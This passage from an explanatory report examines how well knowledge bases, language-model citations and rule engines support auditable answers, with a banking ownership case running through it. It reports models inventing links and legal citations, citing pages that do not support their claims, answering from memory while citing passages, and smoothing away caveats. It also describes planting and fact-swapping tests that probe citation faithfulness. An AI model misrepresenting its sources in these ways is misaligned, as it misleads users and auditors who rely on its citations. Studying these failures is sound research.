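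That is partly because a schema fixes in advance which types of entity and relation a knowledge base may contain. As Safavi and Koutra explain, this makes complex queries accurate and consistent, but people have to design and maintain the schema, and it limits what they can record. A bare triple also leaves out the conditions under which a fact holds. In Zappa's example, two databases record different sugars at the same position on a protein. The records contradict each other only if both observations come from the same tissue, which the triples alone don't show. Wikidata's qualifiers, like the year in the Albany query, can supply such details when an editor fills them in.

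Entries also go out of date. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested language models on obscure Wikidata facts, and its audit of 557 of the questions found errors in the answer key. Wikidata still listed the streaming company Roku's headquarters as Los Gatos, although the company had moved to San Jose in 2019. It also gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, while Wikipedia gives 2017. Reliability depended on the type of fact. Every river mouth the auditors checked was correct, but river mouths rarely change. Companies often change addresses, directors and owners, which are facts a bank needs.

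References can be weak too. Wikidata's policy asks for a source behind each statement, but some references record only that someone imported the statement from a Wikimedia project such as Wikipedia. An auditor who follows a reference to Wikipedia then has to depend on Wikipedia's own sources. *SQuIREL* (2026), which scores how well Wikidata documents each entity, discards such references because they break the policy. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) examined articles about notable people and found that the cited sources did not support about 27% of the claims it checked in the body text. Some of those claims may well be true, but the citation errors show why an auditor should open the source.

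Automatic checks and repairs can make the facts drawn from a knowledge base more accurate. *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applied them to facts from DBpedia, which software extracts largely from Wikipedia. After repair, up to 98% of the facts in selected sets were correct. None of these samples gives an error rate for Wikidata or DBpedia as a whole.

People also increasingly build knowledge graphs with opaque models, which makes the graphs' contents harder to explain. For *Towards Explainable Automated Knowledge Engineering with Human-in-the-loop*, Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl interviewed 13 specialists who build or study knowledge graphs. Many worried about the black-box models in their own pipelines, and the interviews revealed gaps in how teams track where data came from. If a neural network extracted Birch's 22% from a scanned filing, the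 triple is easy to read, but the reason it contains that figure may be as obscure as anything in a language model.

Language models can help maintain knowledge bases, as Razniewski and colleagues suggested in 2021. For example, a model can flag the proposed triple (Leonardo da Vinci, has won, Turing Award) as unlikely. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) presents a method that is easier to check. Its system searches the web for documents relevant to Wikidata statements that lack a required reference, so a curator can read the documents instead of trusting the model.

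Knowledge bases are often incomplete and sometimes wrong. Their advantage is that whoever finds the Roku error can correct it in a minute, and the next query will return San Jose.

### Changing one fact in a model's parameters

Researchers in knowledge editing have tried to make language models as easy to correct as knowledge bases. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models*, sort the methods into four families. The first retrains the model on the correction while limiting how much its parameters can change. The second stores corrections in a separate memory that the system consults, which reintroduces something like a knowledge base. The third trains a second network to compute the necessary change. The fourth, location-based editing, finds the parameters that matter most for a fact and changes only those.

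Location-based editing shows most clearly why side effects occur. One step in a layer multiplies an incoming list of numbers, k, by a grid of parameters, W, to produce an output, Wk. Suppose k is the list that arises when the model processes "Alan Turing died in the town of". The editor first searches for an output v that would lead the model to continue with "Wilmslow". The smallest change to the grid that turns k into v is:

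W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k now gives exactly v, but the same grid also processes every other prompt. For a prompt with the list q, the output shifts by (v − Wk) multiplied by (k·q)/(k·k), which measures how much the two lists overlap. If they don't overlap, the output stays the same. If the measure is 0.6, the output moves 60% as far as Turing's did. Published methods choose the change more carefully to protect patterns that the model uses often. They cannot protect everything, because a layer can hold at most some tens of thousands of patterns with no overlap, and a large model can reproduce millions of facts.

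An edit can also be too narrow. After a successful correction, the model should say "Wilmslow" when asked where the author of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" died, and it should still give Turing's birthplace as London. The benchmark RippleEdits tests both kinds of consequence. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran 100 single edits from it on several models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which write from left to right, and diffusion models, which fill in masked words. On questions about other facts about the same subject, which the edit should not have changed, the Llama and Qwen models scored between 0.41 and 0.65, and the diffusion models scored between 0.51 and 0.73. All of them scored a perfect 1.00 on a test of whether related facts survived when an edit added a new one. The averages include only edits that took hold, which ranged from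 18 to 99 depending on the model and method, so they can't be used for a ranking.

Removing knowledge from a language model can also damage what it knows about related topics. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight "unlearning" methods, which try to make a model lose a whole topic, in this case hazardous biology. It used nearly 353,000 questions to measure what else a version of Llama 3 lost. All eight methods damaged neighbouring topics, most severely those closest to the target, so removing virology might also worsen answers about allergies. The pattern was almost identical in three other models, which suggests that the methods cause it. Deleting a topic is much blunter than correcting a fact, and all these models are small by current standards, so we don't yet know how well editing would work on the strongest models. A bank that rents such a model usually cannot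 access its parameters to edit them anyway.

### GPTKB, a knowledge base extracted from a model

In 2021, Razniewski argued that nobody can list what a language model contains. He later worked with Hu and others on a way to list a good part of it, which produced GPTKB, a series of knowledge bases whose facts come entirely from OpenAI's models.

The program starts with a single entity, Vannevar Bush, and asks the model for triples about him. It picks out the names in the answers, such as MIT, and asks for triples about each of those. In the first version it reached Alan Turing in two steps and stopped after ten rounds. Further steps merge duplicate relations and entities. To estimate accuracy, the researchers draw random triples, search the web for evidence, and have another language model judge whether the evidence supports each one. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) and Hu and colleagues' papers of 2024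 and 2026 report these figures:

| Version | Source model | Entities | Triples | Cost of model use | Judged true | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 2.9 million | 101 million | $3,500 | 31% | 7% |
| 1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 6.1 million | 100 million | over $14,000 | 75.5% | 19.5% |
| 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 | 1.6 million | 38.4 million | $6,992 | 92.8% | 0.5% |

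The judge rated most of the remaining triples as plausible but unconfirmed (61% in the first version). For version 2.0, people also checked 200 triples and found 94.5% true and 2.0% false.

The gain from GPTKB 1.5 to 2.0 is probably smaller than it looks. Version 2.0 attaches a short description to each entity, for example to distinguish Munich the Bavarian capital from *Munich* the 2005 film, and the judges saw these descriptions. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that when the automatic judge rated triples without the descriptions, the share judged true fell to 80.0% and the share judged false rose to 7.7%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from clearer labelling, which is valuable but doesn't make the underlying model more accurate.

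Even if only 0.5% to 2% of version 2.0's triples are false, it contains roughly 190,000 to 770,000 false statements, with nothing to distinguish them from the true ones. Ghosh and colleagues found that 23.0% of version 1.5's triples about business were false, compared with 17.5% of those about locations. They note that business facts are more numerical and change more often. Newer models still make factual mistakes. Giordano and colleagues extracted from GPT-6-Luna the claim that San Francisco's Transamerica Pyramid has two wings near its base, when they are near the top.

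The website for version 2.0 invites users to audit the provenance of individual facts, but it shows how the program told entities apart, not which documents support the facts. For example, a user can see that the program matched "The Big Apple" to New York City, which other entities it considered, and the "source triple" in which the name appeared (Emerald City, contrasts with, The Big Apple). GPT-5.1 generated that triple too, rather than extracting it from a document, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that version 2.0 attaches no references to its triples. If Birch's 22% stake appeared in such a knowledge base, an auditor could check that the program had identified the right Birch, but she would still have to find the filing to verify the stake.

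GPTKB is more useful for examining GPT-5.1, the model it was extracted from. Anyone can query 38.4 million of the model's statements at once, count them by country or look for contradictions, which would otherwise take a huge number of separate prompts. The list is incomplete, because other prompts would draw out other facts. Correcting an error in GPTKB, such as a wrong place of death, also doesn't change the answer GPT-5.1 gives.

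## Do citations show where an answer came from?

The facts in GPTKB have no references because GPT-5.1 generated them from its parameters. Many professional tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to try to avoid this problem. A program first fetches documents, and the model then writes its answer from them, usually with citations. An analyst can open the source, and anyone who finds a mistake in it can correct the document without changing the model.

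A bank that built such a system for its ownership checks might set it up like this:

1. Beforehand, a program cuts the bank's filings and register entries into passages of perhaps 100 tokens and indexes them.
2. When an analyst asks whether Keller controls Cedar, a search program ranks the passages. It may look for shared words, or turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers and compare those.
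3. The system numbers the best five or so and puts them in the prompt, with the question and an instruction to cite them.
4. The model writes its answer one token at a time, including markers such as "[2]".

*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan et al., 2025) explains that systems that write citations as part of the answer typically treat the markers as ordinary tokens. In "Birch owns 22% of Cedar [2]", the model predicts the "[2]" in the same way as the "22%", so the figure need not have come from passage 2. Other systems write the answer first and then search for passages that match it, so those passages cannot have influenced the answer.

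An auditor should ask whether the cited source exists, whether it supports the statement, and whether the model relied on it. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) define a faithful citation, in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, as one where the passage supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it.

### Links that lead nowhere

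Invented sources are the easiest failure to catch. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (April 2026) tested the web links that models cite. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these pages may once have existed.

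Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of invented links, 13.3%, in its "deep research" mode, in which a model runs many searches and writes a long report. Another 5.2% of its links led to pages that had since disappeared. OpenAI's deep research agent invented 3.5% of its links. On a separate set of expert questions, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links were dead, as were 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude's rate was 17.4% on questions about healthcare and medicine.

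Dead links are largely fixable. When Rao and colleagues gave the models a small program for testing links, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1% for all three, and GPT-5.1's fell from 16.0% to 0.6% on the same questions. The program could not classify about a fifth of the links from GPT-5.1 and Claude, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. Newer models may need less help. In a May 2026 test, one of 2,159 links from GPT-5.4 failed.

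A statement can be true even if the link cited for it is invented. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests agents on investment research, gives the example of a report on Synopsys's $35 billion acquisition of Ansys. The deal was real, but the page cited for it had never existed.

### Real pages that don't support the claim

The May 2026 test comes from a team at the accounting firm PwC. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models answer research questions with web searches, then fetched each cited page and had another model judge it. These are four of the results:

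| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column measures whether the cited page supports the claim. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it, or left the judge uncertain, so a failed claim could still be true. A reader who clicked on a GPT-5.4 citation would nearly always reach a relevant page, but about half the time that page would not back up the sentence.

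Cited pages supported a smaller share of models' claims when the models could search longer. When GPT-5.4 was limited to two searches or other tool calls, the pages it cited supported 79% of its cited claims. With a limit of 150 calls, support fell to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. Longer searches may also lead models to make more ambitious claims, which are harder to support.

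Citation errors are often small but consequential. One financial report in *Deep FinResearch Bench* stated that Britain's competition authority closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the page it cited, from the authority itself, gives the date as 3 November. In that test, 10% to 20% of the agents' claims could not be verified from their citations.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (August 2026) traced such errors through three open research systems. Each system passes material between several models. Some search and summarise, others write notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. Summaries of a single document were mostly sound, with mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences in MS-Agent. In Nvidia's AI-Q, where a model summarised all the results of a search together, the figure was 62.0%. These mistakes include missing citations as well as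 false statements.

In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors that reached the final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its inputs did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues raised the share of properly supported sentences by about five percentage points by telling the orchestrator not to use uncited material and giving it the original snippets instead of another model's notes. The percentages are rough because the study used only 20 research questions, but passing on the original text makes sense for any system with several stages.

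Some papers confusingly use "faithfulness" to mean how well the cited text supports an answer. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave highly relevant answers to scientific questions but scored only 0.417 for "citation faithfulness" in this sense. The paper infers that the model answered mainly from memory. But a model that misread the cited text would also score badly, so the low score can't establish that.

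### Medical answers with quotations

A doctor between patients has little time to search a 100-page guideline for the sentence a citation refers to. One solution is to make the model quote its source word for word. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models, 222 artificial questions and four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. A program checked that each quotation appeared in the guideline, and a model judged whether the quotation supported every part of the claim.

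Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The rate of full support was 75.6% for GPT-5.4 and 78.3% for GPT-5 mini, the best model. Most of the remaining claims had partial support. For example, Claude advised low-dose aspirin to reduce a pregnant patient's risk of preeclampsia, "started from 12 weeks' gestation". The quotation covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but did not include when to start.

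In most such cases, the evidence was in the text given to the model, but the model did not quote enough of it. When a second model searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Telling models to support every point of a claim also helped most of them. SourceCheckup, an earlier audit summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found that at least half of models' medical responses were not fully supported by the web pages they cited. The two results are not directly comparable, because the newer test supplied the right guidelines and used questions written to fit them. Results would probably be worse on doctors' real questions.

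### Legal authorities

Courts have punished lawyers for invented citations since *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, when a New York attorney cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The number has grown partly because many more people now use these models, and perhaps because judges are more vigilant. But the paper also cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

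Retrieval helps, but how much it helps today is unclear. The best-known test, *Hallucination-free?* (2025), found errors in 17% to 33% of answers from commercial legal research tools, including some that vendors had advertised as free of hallucinations. A 2024 study of general models without such tools had found error rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). All of those systems are now old. More recent evidence is mainly individual cases, which show that the problem persists but don't establish how common it is. In one from October 2026, cited in *Commit or Abstain?*, a person who had drafted papers filed in a federal court admitted relying on a Westlaw AI tool's legal propositions without checking them.

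In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender described what might happen if an AI assistant were asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The assistant might give a sensible-sounding answer and cite a real case, but "the case does not say what the AI assistant said it says". Checking that the case exists would not catch this error.

A cited case may contain the right words without being valid authority for the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a citation must support the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date, court and stage of proceedings. For example, a Texas ruling that a higher court has since overturned could match a sentence perfectly but be useless to a lawyer in Missouri. Legal databases already record much of this information, so a system could check part of it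 automatically.

### Lost qualifications and unread evidence

A report's conclusion can be too strong even when every citation is correct. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026) measured how often agents smooth claims by dropping the doubts and conditions in their sources. For each main conclusion, one model collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that contradicted or limited it. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1, for no smoothing, to 5. One report claimed that a method of training models on private data "fundamentally resolves" a statistical problem while "strictly preserving" privacy. According to the evidence, the method only reduces the problem, and attacks on privacy remain possible.

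On one set of research questions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more, the study's threshold for materially misleading, was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates depend on a fine judgement, and when the judge gave a 3 or more, a human annotator agreed only 62% of the time.

One cause is that agents often don't read what they cite. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%; they relied on search snippets for the rest. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match their conclusions to the evidence. Luna's rate fell from 29% to 12% and Sonnet's from 61% to 25%. Neither change alone reduced the rates nearly as much.

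An agent can also reach a slanted conclusion because of which sources it reads. Suppose a drug has ten studies, six favourable and four unfavourable. If a favourable study counts as +1 and an unfavourable one as −1, the average is +0.2. An agent that reads only the first four studies on a list will get an average of +1 if the favourable studies come first and −1 if the unfavourable ones do. It can cite all four correctly in either case.

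In September 2026, Xiao, Wang and colleagues ran a more realistic version of this test in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, using two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, on 200 questions from medical reviews. When they put supporting studies first instead of opposing ones, the average of what the models read shifted by 0.24 on the scale from −1 to +1. Their correction, which gives extra weight to documents the agent was unlikely to open and uses predictions for those it never opened, reduced the shift to 0.15. The method needs a list of all the candidate documents and a record of the agent's probability of choosing each one, which customers of a commercial research service are unlikely to have.

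### The planting test

It is harder to tell whether a model relied on a source, because the citation can look exactly the same whether or not it did. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer from its parameters and then cite any passage that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization and have devised a way to detect it.

Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers, on Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer. After the model answered, they copied a short statement from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. A model that cites passages for their meaning should ignore the added words. When the statement reappeared in the new answer, Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the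 time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55% if the first answer had cited it for something else.

The experiment had no control, so it didn't show how often the model would have cited those passages anyway. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026), Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with a control. They began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave it five passages per question, and required exactly one citation per sentence. From each sentence with a citation, they took the four consecutive words with the most letters and added them to a passage that the sentence had not cited.

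In one test, Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. Passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, even though passage 1 was still there.

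The control is the same set of passages without the planted words, and the effect of planting is the difference between the two citation rates. In the main test the control rate has to be zero, because removing the four planted words restores the original prompt, and a model that always picks the most probable token will repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage. On Natural Questions, the citation moved to the doctored passage for 52 of 371 claims (14.0%), compared with none in the control.

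The control matters much more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If a tester counts any citation of the passage, the control rate for these passages is 100%, so the tester can't learn anything from a high rate after planting. This makes the 55% in the original study hard to interpret. The 57% doesn't have this problem, and it may be higher than the 14% because of differences in the model, the prompt and the scoring.

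Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. The table gives the share of claims whose citation followed the planted words:

| Question set | Original Qwen | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
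| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training for correct answers did not make the citations more faithful, which makes sense because the training never penalised a wrong citation. The only statistically significant change was a decline in faithfulness, in R-Search on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect changes of about seven percentage points, so it may have missed a small improvement.

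Khan and Bhuyan give a pooled rate of 10.7% for the original model. Their published counts add up to 170 of 1,987 claims, or 8.6%, so they presumably weighted the question sets by something other than their number of claims. The range from 2.9% to 14.8% is more informative, because it shows that a rate measured on one kind of text may not apply to another.

All four models had 7 billion parameters and came from the same base model, so these rates are weak evidence about today's strongest models. The agents were also limited to five fixed passages, although their developers had trained them to search. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have cited the cartoon passage in a clumsy attempt to follow instructions, since the prompt told it to answer from the passages and the cartoon passage contained the words of the answer after the planting. Either way, the citation depended on words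 planted in a passage that had nothing to do with the original answer.

### Changing the fact in the source

The planting test shows what attracts a citation. To find out where the answer itself came from, a tester can change the fact in the source and see whether the answer changes too. In November 2026, Abbas, Zia and Windridge did this in *Cited but Unused*, mostly with dates. They replaced a date everywhere in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model gave the false date, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original date, which was no longer in the passages, it had used its parameters.

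Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% with 14 billion. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 15.7%. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory had citations, about the same as for answers from the passages. A reader therefore could not have told the two kinds of answer apart by looking for a missing citation.

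How often a model answers from memory depends on how believable the false date is. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen did so in 4.6% of cases when the testers moved the date by two to five years, and in 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. So the test partly measures whether a model rejects an implausible source, which can be desirable. The largest Qwen did even better in about a quarter of cases. It gave the date from the passage, added the date it remembered, and said the source seemed wrong, which is what an auditor would want.

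Abbas and colleagues also checked whether ordinary support tests, which use a smaller model to judge whether a passage entails a statement, could identify answers that came from memory. The tests did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues' explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the passage does support it. This is a sound argument about normal use, but in their experiment the edited passages contradicted the remembered dates, and a good support test should have detected that. The result may be due as much to the smaller models' poor handling of dates as to how models choose citations.

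Comparing the probability that the model gave the disputed token with and without the passages produced a better signal. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.79, which Abbas and colleagues consider too inaccurate to act on. The signal detects whether the model could have produced the fact without the passages, but a model that could may still have taken it from them. Studies such as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) look inside the model for the mechanism that produces citations.

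### Auditing claim by claim

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes making research agents auditable claim by claim. An ordinary log records that the system searched for "Birch", opened three filings and wrote a report, but not which filing supports the 22% or whether another filing gave a different figure. Under the proposal, the system would keep a graph that links each important claim to specific evidence, marks whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim, and can be queried later. The system would check these links while it writes.

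They propose four measures, which would work roughly like this for a report on Keller. Provenance coverage is the share of key claims with a link to evidence. Provenance soundness is whether the linked evidence supports those claims. Contradiction transparency is whether the report discloses conflicting evidence, such as an older filing that puts Birch's stake at 12%. Audit effort is how much work it takes to check all this, which matters because even a perfect graph with 4,000 links would not help a reviewer who has only an hour.

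Current practice falls well short of this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research and found that 83% had published their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

Checks on individual claims already exist. *Dr.Credit* (2026) prompts a model to split a claim into its factual parts, keeping every name, number, date and condition, and to test each part against the cited text alone. "Birch has owned 22% of Cedar since 2021" has at least three parts: the owner, the percentage and the date. A filing that confirms only the first two gets partial credit. This check would have caught the unsupported starting date in the aspirin advice.

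Qian and colleagues' system checks citations as it writes an answer. It drafts the answer and discards each statement that its cited passage does not entail. It then extracts further evidence from the passages one at a time, checks that too, and has the model combine the statements that pass into a final answer. Citations improved across five open models with no loss of accuracy. The model can still reintroduce an error when it combines the statements, so a bank should run the checks again on the finished text.

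### Is a correct citation enough?

A lawyer may remember a rule and only afterwards find a case to cite for it, and nobody objects if the case is good. By the same reasoning, an auditor who opens Birch's filing and reads "22%" has all the support she needs for that statement, even if the model took the figure from its parameters. In the ISO/IEC terms, the citation is a justification. That seems enough for a single fact from an authoritative, current source, provided someone reads the source.

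Whether a model relied on the source it cites matters once that source changes. Suppose Birch sells part of its stake and the bank replaces the old filing with one that says 12%. A model that relied on the filing will now answer 12%, but one that relied on its parameters may still answer 22% and cite the new filing, as the models in Abbas and colleagues' study did with altered dates.

A correct citation is also weak evidence for a conclusion that depends on weighing many documents. If the model first concludes that a customer's account of his wealth is credible and then looks for support, it will probably find some. The auditor can confirm every cited passage without learning about the documents that count against the conclusion. A good lawyer also looks for contrary authority, but checking that the cited passages support the conclusion doesn't test whether the model did the same.

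A bank can test for reliance itself, at least for simple facts, by running the test of Abbas and colleagues on a copy of its own system. A tester changes Birch's stake in every passage that mentions it and asks the question again. If the model still gives the old figure, the bank can't assume that its citations for such facts show where the answers came from. The tester should repeat this with many companies, including well-known ones, whose shareholdings the model is more likely to have learned in training.

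## Can a language model pass the reasoning to a system that can be checked?

A bank can do without much of this testing if the model only translates the analyst's question into a formal language and a conventional program works out the answer. The translation may be a database query (like the SPARQL query about incomes in Albany), a set of logical rules, or program code, which a database, rule engine or code interpreter then runs. The model may also write a mathematical proof, which a proof checker accepts or rejects. Given the same input, these programs normally produce the same result every time, and an auditor can rerun them without the model.

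The model has less to write when the question is routine. For a question that a bank asks every day, experts can write the rules once, so the model only has to pick the right rule and fill in the customer's name. For an unusual question, the model may have to write the rules too, which gives it more chances to make a mistake.

### The ownership case, step by step

Suppose company A owns 60% of B and 25% of C, and B owns 30% of C. Does A control C? Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Enterprise Knowledge Graphs with Large Language Models and Ontological Reasoning*, a paper with two co-authors from the Bank of Italy, write the control test as three rules in Vadalog, the logic language behind the Bank Gamma example:

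```
1.  Owns(x, y, s)  →  ControlledShares(x, y, y, s)
2.  Control(x, z), Owns(z, y, s)  →  ControlledShares(x, z, y, s)
3.  ControlledShares(x, _, y, s), ts = sum(s), ts > 0.5  →  Control(x, y)
```

Here x, y and z stand for any companies, and s for a share. ControlledShares(x, z, y, s) means that x commands a share s of y through z. Under rule 1, a company commands the shares it owns itself. Under rule 2, it also commands the shares owned by any company it controls. Under rule 3, it controls a company once the shares it commands in that company add up to more than half.

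The engine starts with the three ownership facts and applies the rules until they produce nothing new:

| Step | Rule | What the step uses | New fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A owns 60% of B | A commands 60% of B |
| 2 | 1 | A owns 25% of C | A commands 25% of C directly |
| 3 | 1 | B owns 30% of C | B commands 30% of C |
| 4 | 3 | Step 1, and 60% is more than 50% | A controls B |
| 5 | 2 | Step 4, and B owns 30% of C | A commands 30% of C via B |
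| 6 | 3 | Steps 2 and 5, and 25% + 30% = 55% | A controls C |

To explain the result, a program traces the table back from step 6 and collects everything that step depends on. It leaves out step 3, because A's control of C doesn't depend on it. The explanation is that A owns 25% of C directly and controls B through a 60% stake, so it also commands B's 30% of C, for a total of 55%. The same table provides counterfactuals. If A's stake in B fell to exactly 50%, step 4 would fail, so steps 5 and 6 would fail too, and A would command only 25% of C.

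A language model that answers directly may also output "yes", and a strong current model probably gets a case this small right. But a model may instead multiply the percentages along the chain, calculate 25% + (60% × 30%) = 43%, and output "no". Either way, the working it prints is a self-explanation and may not show how it reached the answer.

*Aligning Knowledge Graphs and Language Models for Factual Accuracy* (Nishat, Coletta and colleagues, 2025) uses an anonymised case from a large European central bank to show how convincing a wrong answer can look. The question was who ultimately controls MyBank. A standard language model added AlphaCorp's 40% stake to the 11% held by an affiliate and named AlphaCorp. The addition was correct, but the model missed that BetaCorp controls AlphaCorp. A second model, trained further on the bank's ownership graph, also named AlphaCorp because it confused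 BetaCorp with a subsidiary called Beta Corp Spa. A rule engine would not confuse the two companies if the graph gives each its own identifier.

Nishat and colleagues' own remedy gives the model a list of numbers that encodes a company's place in the graph. The model then named BetaCorp correctly in this case. But an auditor can't read those numbers, and the model still does the reasoning, so the remedy improves accuracy without improving auditability.

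### Putting a derivation into plain language

Few customers or examiners want to read Vadalog, so Baldazzi and colleagues have a program turn each step into a sentence of the form "Since..., then...", using a glossary that gives a phrase for each relation. For step 5, this would give "Since A controls B and B owns 0.30 shares of C, then A controls 0.30 of C via B." The result is complete but tedious, so a language model, Llama 2, rewrites it with the instruction "Please produce a more readable version of the explanation." They had also tried training the model on questions and answers made from the derivations, but by itself that model could not handle complex questions about why a fact held.

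*Please, Vadalog, tell me why* (Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues, 2024) presents a demonstration version, built for the same kind of graph, that adds a check. When a user asks, for example, "Why does A control C?", the system confirms that the engine derived that fact before explaining it. A chatbot without this check might invent a reason for something false.

The example shared by both papers loses a step when it is rewritten, although both describe the rewritten explanations as highly accurate. In the example, A owns 56% of B, which owns 62% of C. The "Since..., then..." version compares both figures with 50%. Llama's version compares only the 62%, and says that A's 56% "translates to" control of B. A customer seeing the rule for the first time may not be able to supply the missing comparison.

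Models leave out more when they explain longer derivations. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026), GPT-4o explained the results of planning software. Its explanations were on average 64% complete for one planning problem and 69% for another when it was given only a minimal set of conflicting constraints. Those figures rose to 84% and 85% when it was given a graph showing how the reasons connect. Explanations with fewer than five reasons could be complete without the graph. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may omit less, but an explanation that leaves out 15% of the reasons could easily omit the one that a customer would dispute.

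Models also tend to emphasise the wrong steps. In *ProofTeller* (Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues, 2025), nine models read computer-generated proofs about cells, recipes and drone flights, and picked the most important steps. Most models chose steps close to the conclusion, while people chose steps from all parts of a proof. In one drone example, a person wrote that a propeller had detached and the drone was unbalanced. A small model wrote that the drone had a warning because of a "warningofdronedamage", which is correct but doesn't help a pilot. The equivalent for a bank would be "A controls C because it commands most of C's shares", with no mention of B. All nine models were small or mid-sized, so the strongest current models may do better.

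The surest way to prevent omissions is to stop the model from choosing which steps to include. In *Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs*, Colombo and Ceri (2025) analyse the Bank of Italy's rules in advance to find a finite set of reasoning patterns, then generate explanations from those patterns. A case like the one above would follow a pattern such as "x holds some shares directly and the rest through a company it controls", and the text for that pattern has to mention both. Colombo and Ceri report that the explanations are guaranteed to be correct and complete, and read about as well as those a language model writes. The bank also doesn't have to send confidential data to an outside supplier. The guarantee is only that the text matches the derivation, which may itself rest on a wrong rule.

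### How often do models get the translation right?

*VADAOrchestra* includes a controlled test on 278 questions about an anonymised central-bank graph of roughly 10,000 triples. Every system could use the same graph, except for a plain model that answered from its parameters. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly, measured by exact match with the expected answer. For GPT-4o, it also shows the share judged correct by another language model, which accepted different wording.

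| How the system answers | Llama 3.3, exact match | GPT-4o, exact match | GPT-4o, judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's parameters | 18% | not reported | not reported |
| From records retrieved into the prompt | 39% | 42% | 60% |
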